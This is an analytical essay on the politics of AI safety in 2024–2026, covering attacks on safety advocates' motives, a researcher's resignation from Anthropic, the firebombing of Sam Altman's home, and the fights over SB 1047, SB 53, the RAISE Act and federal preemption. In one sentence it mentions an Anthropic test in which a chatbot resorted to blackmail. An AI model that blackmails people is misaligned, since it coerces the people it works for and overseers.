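"Doomer" and "cult" are charges of fanaticism. Many people in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or from the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, says rationalism drew in "a few cults along the way". But he also reports that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once organized a LessWrong reading group. Brockman later became a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much of what safety advocates want, so a background in that community doesn't determine anyone's views on regulation. "Doomer" is also imprecise, because it suits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain, much better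 than it suits someone who wants audits in case a small risk turns out to be real.

The usual charge of self-interest is regulatory capture, where a company gets rules that protect it from competitors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs with backing from Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, did invest early in Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest, and groups that take their money should disclose it when they comment on Anthropic or its rivals. It doesn't show that the groups chose their positions to make the donors richer.

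Trump has made nearly the opposite charge. NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reports that in September 2026 he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two charges conflict, because the same rules can't both ruin Anthropic and give it control of the market.

The charge of hidden funding starts from a documented fact. The Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, calls the result "the Doomer Industrial Complex". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) describes how he and an OpenAI executive had already suggested that some safety groups serve themselves or billionaire backers. A match between a grant and an opinion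 doesn't show that the money bought the opinion, as the charge implies, because donors look for people who already agree with them.

The best evidence that concern about AI is partisan is that Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do and consider it more important. But most Republicans also say the government is doing too little to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, helped gather signatures for a declaration on AI that both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed.

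Critics make most of the same charges against the industry. Self-interest is easy to infer, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and funds political advocacy about AI. Ties to one party are also documented, as Sacks went from the Trump White House to running his own AI super PAC. The claim that technologists worship a coming "machine god" is as hard to test as the claim that safety advocates are a cult.

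### From a resignation to a "hoax"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted seven tweets announcing that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The thread also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes most of it.

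Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as an earlier safety-related resignation from OpenAI received. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so probably far fewer people read the thread.

In interviews, Coxon added some qualifications and dropped others. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also told Axios that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and that he worried about what it might do under pressure.

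On 12 September Dario Amodei published his call for slower development and said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. By then accounts on the technology right were attacking safety groups as woke, as doomers and as fronts for effective altruism.

Trump joined in on 14 September with six posts on his social network. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and both his impeachments. Gulf News' *I am the hoax buster* reports that he also called opponents of the technology "Traitors" and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet* quotes another post, in which he predicted, without naming anyone, that people would soon learn the critics were working for others who didn't have America's interests at heart.

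To call something a hoax is to accuse people of lying. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave reporters a milder version, saying Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A reasonable person could agree with that forecast without thinking that Coxon had deceived anyone.

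### What 10,000 tweets can show

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting attacks on safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticized METR, an organization that tests AI models. Each line of attack existed before September but became much more common after Coxon's resignation.

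Johnston concludes that much of the material came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organizations. The group included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy group Alliance for the Future. He also reports heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see talk of danger as industry hype.

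Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025. His stake in the answer is a reason to check his method, which has three problems.

He looked for accounts that were spreading the attacks, so his sample can show that people with industry ties took part, but not what share of all critics they were. One of his nine lines, unlike the others, is an argument about policy. It holds that existing liability law, which lets victims sue, can take the place of new regulation. Counting it as part of a backlash makes the attack on motives look bigger than it was.

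The third problem is that a spike doesn't prove coordination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of accounts posts 100 tweets a day about AI, ten of which attack effective altruism. Then AI becomes the biggest story in the country, and the same accounts post 1,000 a day. If one in ten still attacks effective altruism, the attacks rise from ten a day to 100 without any coordination or change in emphasis. Johnston's charts show the frequency of tweets, but the share of each account's AI tweets that attack effective altruism would be a fairer measure. Safety advocates also posted far more that week, for the same reason.

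Evidence of coordination would include payments, shared drafts, or the same unusual wording on several accounts within minutes of each other. A comparison with critics who have no ties to the industry would also help. If their attacks rose just as quickly, the news would be enough to explain the increase.

Johnston may still be right. A venture capital firm that funds political advocacy and posts attacks on advocates of regulation is pursuing its interests openly, and readers should know about the connection. But he has much better evidence of who took part than of who, if anyone, organized it.

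### Who pays creators

Safety groups pay people to make videos about AI risk, and some readily say so. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got only about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel's videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60 per cent of their content must be about AI's effects on society.

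The Inquirer, which reports these figures, doesn't give the price of ControlAI's two deals, but it does say that Green made his video as a paid post. Green leans towards thinking it's "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. So a sponsor can pay for a video even if the presenter doesn't share its views, though viewers may not realize that.

At the fellowship's closing event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video about the Anthropic test in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video flopped at first, but after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail from Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views. This is only one anecdote, but it shows the kind of advice a paid creator may hear.

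The charge that the other side pays its influencers can rest on much weaker evidence. In January 2026, Johnston (2026) pointed to similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Johnston inferred payment from the resemblance, without citing a contract or a sum. Similar wording is a good reason to ask whether someone supplied a script, but influencers also copy each other without being paid.

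Disclosure rules are a weak safeguard here. American rules on paid endorsements deal mainly with products, so a creator who takes money to argue about policy may have no clear legal duty to tell viewers. Labels are also easy to miss. In "Going Native" (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people an article labeled as sponsored, and fewer than one in ten recognized it as advertising. A creator who wants viewers to know about a sponsor should name it aloud at the start.

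### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he faces federal charges as well as state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson.

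Officers found a document on Moreno-Gama that discussed "our impending extinction" and advocated killing AI executives. It was titled "Your Last Warning" and listed names and addresses (Local News Matters, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police were trying to identify a woman who had called his hotel and might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

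Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a car outside the same house. The jasmi.news essay *AI populism's warning shots* treats this as a second attack on Altman. But The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested the two suspects for negligently discharging a gun, which makes a link to AI much less clear.

Industry supporters immediately blamed safety advocates. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that irresponsible ideas "do have consequences". But he also asked industry leaders to tone down their own rhetoric, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026).

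Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member of either. PauseAI added that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

Critics of OpenAI used the attack differently. Altman had responded with a blog post that called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence. If extinction warnings incite violence, his did too. Altman also suggested that a magazine profile he called "incendiary" had put him in more danger, then said he regretted using that word.

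The documents are good evidence that the attacker feared extinction. They don't show that milder language from safety advocates would have prevented the attack, especially if he was psychotic. No one in the established groups incited him under US law, which requires speech aimed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Transformer interpreted the sympathetic reaction online as a sign of wider anger at billionaires, much of it from people with no interest in AI safety.

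Still, advocates can't dismiss the charge entirely. People who believe that a few named people are about to kill everyone could see violence as justified, and Tech Policy Press notes that other extremist movements have used visions of the end of the world to justify violence. Nathan Kalmoe's "Fueling the Fire" (2014) found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. An extinction warning isn't a violent metaphor, so this is only indirect evidence. It suggests that advocates should say clearly, before an attack as well as after one, that violence is wrong and would set their cause back. The same applies to a president who describes critics of AI as traitors.

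### Whether attacks on motives work

Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested such attacks in "The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists" (2018). In two experiments, 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims. Some claims came with a criticism of the evidence, some with an attack on the scientist, and some with both. Alleging a conflict of interest lowered people's opinion of the claim about as much as alleging fraud or criticizing the evidence did. Doubts about the scientist's education, or a reputation for sloppiness, made little difference.

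This suggests that "she takes money from an investor in Anthropic" is a more dangerous attack than "she belongs to a cult". Insults can also hurt the person who makes them. In "Hot topics in science communication" (2019), Lars König and Regina Jucks found that people trusted a debater less when he used aggressive language.

But participants in Barnes's experiments encountered unfamiliar claims and heard no defence. In a real campaign, people would have heard of AI, might already dislike the attacker, and would probably see a reply. The September backlash doesn't seem to have won over the public. The gap between the parties on AI regulation was no wider in October than in the spring, and in a November poll 58 per cent said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

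Johnston thinks the backlash was working, and cites the White House's participation. But Trump was already talking about the need to win at AI when the campaign had barely begun, so he may not have needed persuading. The backlash might have kept some Republican legislators from supporting regulation, and the polls wouldn't measure that.

### Choosing a reply

An advocate can disclose an awkward fact early, rebut a charge, expose who funds the attacker, or say nothing.

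Disclosing a damaging fact early is the best choice when someone will find it anyway. Psychologists call this stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors were less influenced by damaging evidence when the lawyer whose case it hurt revealed it first. In a study by Lara Dolnik and colleagues (2003), the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors what the tactic was for.

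Coxon's case shows the value of presenting evidence against a financial motive early. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That answers the charge that he was trying to raise the value of his Anthropic stock. But he said it in an interview, which many people who saw the thread will not have read. In the thread itself, he only denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and someone running a marketing stunt would deny it too.

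Disclosing a conflict of interest can also leave the audience worse off. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough. A safety group that names its donors therefore still has to let outsiders check its work.

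A rebuttal works best against a specific, false charge. PauseAI's statement about Moreno-Gama is a good model because it gave the number of messages and admitted that one was ambiguous, so reporters who found the forum posts had nothing to reveal. Even a successful rebuttal may not undo all the damage. In "Belief Echoes" (2016), Emily Thorson gave people false negative information about a fictional politician and corrected it immediately. Most accepted the correction, yet they still liked him less than people who had never seen the claim. Rebutting the label "cult" is useless because no fact would disprove it, so it is better to restate the policy and the evidence for it.

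Exposing the attacker's funders helps when the audience thinks the attacker is independent. In "Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors" (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack advertisements from unknown groups were more effective than the same attacks from candidates, but that revealing the groups' donors removed this advantage. However, exposure may also lead people to conclude that everyone's views are paid for and stop listening to either side. This favours whichever side is content with the current law, usually advocates of light regulation. Exposure also doesn't answer the attacker's argument, and claiming coordination without proof gives the attacker an easy rebuttal.

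Silence makes sense when few people have heard the charge, because a reply would spread it, but it makes no sense once the president has posted the charge. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's philanthropy (formerly Open Philanthropy), declined to comment to the Inquirer, and Tallinn didn't respond. The article still mentioned Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments in Anthropic, without an explanation from either man.

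### Companies that warn about what they build

None of those replies fully answers critics who ask why the leaders of AI companies keep building AI if they believe it could kill everyone. After the midterms, The Dossier asked this about Amodei, who was preparing to take Anthropic public, and claimed that Americans had voted against his "creepy brand" of AI. Exit polls don't support that claim, since they showed that voters put the economy first.

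One accusation is that AI executives don't believe their own warnings and use them to make their products sound powerful. A much more serious accusation, incompatible with the first, is that they believe the warnings and build the technology anyway.

There is good evidence against the first version as a general explanation. Altman published his 2015 warning before OpenAI existed, and Coxon says senior people express more fear in private than in public. Johnston reports that in July, two months before the surge of attention, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed pacing development. A sincere warning can still help sell a product, and a company may choose which dangers to publicize with that in mind.

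Anthropic replies to the second version that someone will build this technology in any case, so it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. This argument assumes that Anthropic's competitors wouldn't slow down if it did, and that its own participation doesn't speed them up much. One reason to doubt the second assumption is Jan Kulveit's account of how worry about safety helped create OpenAI, which then accelerated the race. Coxon accepts that his former colleagues are sincere, but he calls the plan a "hubristic gamble" and thinks that before taking it, they should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

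The Algorithmic Bridge argues that the reply also fails with the public. A construction worker who hears that AI may ruin his life doesn't want a lecture on game theory, and promises of future cures don't help someone who lost her job yesterday. In its view, better messaging can't fix this because people are angry about what the companies are doing. This argument is more convincing than The Dossier's advice to talk about AI's benefits, because many voters already disbelieve those claims.

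Safety advocates are vulnerable to the same charge when they seem close to the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticizes its safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that nobody should trust AI executives to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous.

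A company could make its reply more credible by supporting a binding limit on itself and its rivals that would cost it money. That would be better evidence of sincerity than another essay, though it wouldn't satisfy people who think the company should stop.

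## Answering a campaign against a bill

In 2024, California's legislature considered Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have placed a binding limit on Anthropic and its rivals. In July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill as written and listed the changes that would win its support. Legislators made some of the changes and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

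Supporters of AI rules did better the following year. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. In September Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and in December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. The lesson for the next campaign depends on whether supporters succeeded because they had better rebuttals, asked for less or gathered more allies.

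### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill's strictest clause barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

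In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents. Investors ran the loudest campaign. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz set up a website that claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave voters a form letter to send. Y Combinator organized the letter claiming that developers could go to jail. In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, as Meta had done in Europe.

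The Chamber of Commerce made two more specific objections. Both were good, and the committee acted on them. The first was that developers could get an exemption only by showing a model was harmless before they trained it, which they could not know without training it. The committee agreed that this made no sense and made the bill stricter by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The second was that developers who let anyone download their models could not shut down copies they no longer controlled. The committee made the bill milder here, limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

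Supporters replied mostly with corrections. The committee's analysis said the bill created no licensing system, applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, and required assessments much like those the companies already claimed to do. Wiener answered the investors in public letters and told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

The bill also had many backers. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 100 Hollywood figures and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign it.

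### What the August concessions bought

Wiener accepted many amendments in mid-August, as the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The state could fine them only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Comparing the final text with Anthropic's letter shows how far legislators went to meet the company's demands.

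| Anthropic's request | Did legislators agree? |
|---|---|
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing power and AI models | Yes |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when courts judge "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, but a supervisory board stayed and grew from five members to nine |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly: they limited fines, but courts could still issue orders |
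| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Only for contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | No |
| Delete the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No |

Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made every change it requested. Fortune reported in August 2024 that, after the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This fell short of an endorsement but was far more favorable than its July letter.

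Other opponents changed their positions much less. In a letter published on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the bill. OpenAI publicly opposed it the same week. In September the venture capital industry's association, NVCA (2024), asked for a veto.

The amendments may have helped the bill through the Assembly, but they didn't make it more popular with legislators. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, before the campaign reached its height. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported that the amended bill passed the Assembly 49–15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29–9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Eight more senators opposed the amended bill than the earlier version. The concessions may have kept the bill from losing more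 votes, or the campaign may have given senators reasons to object to a bill that few had noticed in May.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not repeat the claims about jail or China. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only law might be justified. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic functions. He feared the bill would give the public "a false sense of security".

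In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this advice while legislators could still change the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, thought Newsom made the bill sound stricter than it was, since it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That summary understates the bill, which could have kept a model off the market.

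Newsom's later conduct is the best evidence about his stated reason. He signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. So he can't have considered a size threshold unacceptable in every bill. He may have found a crude threshold acceptable when the duties attached to it were light.

A bill aimed at risky uses of AI, which he seemed to want in his message, would have faced wider opposition. Thousands of companies use AI to make decisions about people, while only a few train the largest models. KQED reports that a 2024 bill on discrimination by automated systems failed after nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble, opposed it.

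Many supporters blamed lobbying. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, was also close to him. These ties show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not what he would have done without it. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, repeated rumours about why Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and called some of them conspiratorial.

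The state Chamber of Commerce listed the veto among the "major policy wins" its advocates had delivered (CalChamber, 2024). Of the 51 bills that the Chamber opposed and that reached Newsom that year, he vetoed 21, or 41 per cent, compared with roughly one in six of all bills. The Chamber's influence could explain the difference, but the Chamber also tends to oppose costly or contentious bills, which a cautious governor might veto anyway.

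### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on the most capable AI models. One of its leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and he then expanded it, drawing on the group's recommendations.

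SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also prohibits them from punishing employees who disclose serious dangers. An intermediate version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. The law does not ban releasing a dangerous model.

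Opponents of SB 53 repeated much of the 2024 case against SB 1047. Trade groups warned of conflicting state rules, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In the bill's defense, Senator Scott Wiener's office said it would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that all of them would face the same rules. The Assembly committee had made a similar point about SB 1047 fifteen months earlier.

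Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project. An important difference was that Anthropic endorsed the bill outright before the final votes. The endorsement made it harder for opponents to claim that no company building these models could accept the law, though they could also cite it as evidence that Anthropic wanted rules that suited its own interests.

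The industry may also have been more worried about other bills that year. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, reports that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent about $200,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, across all the bills they lobbied on. TechNet also paid for advertisements against AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Child-safety groups and well-organized parents campaigned hard for that stricter bill, but Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53.

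### The RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 by 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It required developers of the largest models to write and publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours and not release any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

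The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable. Other opponents said that separate state laws would burden developers and help China. A super PAC also began a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. He and Gounardes replied, as Wiener had, that the bill held companies to promises they had already made. More than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul to ask her to sign the bill without changes.

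Hochul asked to replace most of the bill's text with language from SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to amend it the following year, which gives the governor great bargaining power once a bill has passed. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but they lost the ban on unsafe releases, and the maximum fines fell by 90 per cent. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and legislators enacted the agreed changes in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when she signed.

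Gounardes celebrated the result as a defeat for Big Tech's attempt to kill the bill. That is fair if the alternative was a veto, but the companies also got a law much closer to the one they already had to obey in California.

### The campaign to override state laws

In the federal fight, advocates of light AI regulation wanted to pass a measure and had to answer a campaign against it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, argued that companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China.

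Their opponents replied that Congress would be removing protections without replacing them. They also talked about children, artists and the rights of states much more than about extinction. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators objected. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the clause. Child-safety groups and unions joined them, and musicians worried about losing a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices.

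Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the freeze to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. She withdrew her support within a day or so, and the Senate removed the whole clause by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators had been persuaded than voted for removal. Cruz voted for it because the deal had collapsed and he had nothing left to defend.

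That coalition was well suited to the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats and expected no help from Democrats on the budget bill, so four Republican votes against it could defeat it. A Republican governor could give a Republican senator a respectable reason to vote no, which a letter from AI researchers probably couldn't.

Republican leaders soon tried again, and by November 2025 they were reported to be circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the order's two main tools: a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous"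 laws. The order also told officials to draft a national law but to leave state protections for children alone, an exemption the July coalition had fought for.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument at every stage, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts the dispute. But threats can work without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, legislators replaced it before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notifying people, and EPIC says it removes important testing requirements. Colorado's business lobby had also wanted a weaker law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

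A White House letter was enough, or nearly enough, to stop an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed requiring public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the technology industry had asked for a veto.

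In Congress, each new proposal to override state laws has been narrower than the last.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget clause | Most AI laws, for ten years |
| June 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz compromise | Most AI laws, for five years, with exemptions |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
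| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered regular audits of leading AI companies in return for the three-year freeze on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which also spared state protections for minors.

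On 19 November Trahan proposed the latest change, floor preemption, which would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed. The coalition may deserve some credit, but Democrats had won both houses of Congress sixteen days earlier, so she had much less need to compromise. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. By early December Congress had passed neither version.

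The industry's main argument has barely changed since 2025. Its trade group CCIA says states introduced 1,134 AI bills that year, but they enacted only 131, about 12 per cent. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is mostly a forecast about growth.

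*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which CCIA's president said that preemption was not an end in itself and that companies needed consistent rules. Conflicting duties are a real problem, especially for small firms. A federal minimum wouldn't solve it, because states could still add different requirements. Supporters of state rules need a better reply than calling the complaint an excuse. One option is for states to copy each other's definitions and deadlines, as New York partly did with California's.

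### Rebuttal, concessions or allies

There is little sign that better rebuttals explain the later successes. Wiener and Bores made much the same case in 2025 as supporters of SB 1047 had made in 2024, and few opponents seem to have given up claims that supporters had refuted. Legislators dealt with the jail claim by deleting the perjury clause, which did more to answer it than any letter about what perjury means. Better arguments fit as an explanation fairly well only in the fight over the federal freeze. The freeze's opponents found an argument about children and states' rights that appealed to Republicans, though they gained new allies at the same time.

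Concessions to a bill's opponents work only if they satisfy the person who can stop the bill. SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Anthropic's move from opposition to near-support in 2024 and then to an endorsement all fit the expectation that weaker measures pass where stronger ones failed and that opponents soften when they get what they asked for. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after its supporters had weakened it, the Blackburn–Cruz compromise collapsed, and Fiefia's bill in Utah died even though it closely resembled SB 53. The White House didn't want a milder version of Fiefia's bill.

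If coalitions explain the results, successful campaigns should have had supporters that failed ones lacked. The Senate vote is the best example. SB 1047 is the clearest counterexample to a simple version of this explanation, since a campaign with actors, a union, women's groups and Nobel-level scientists still lost. Those allies lacked leverage over Newsom. For SB 53, Wiener had the support of an AI company and the governor's own advisers, who were fewer but more useful allies. The parents who wrote to Hochul may have helped secure her signature, but they didn't get the unchanged bill they wanted.

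| Case | New argument? | Weaker measure? | Important new allies? | Result for supporters of state rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
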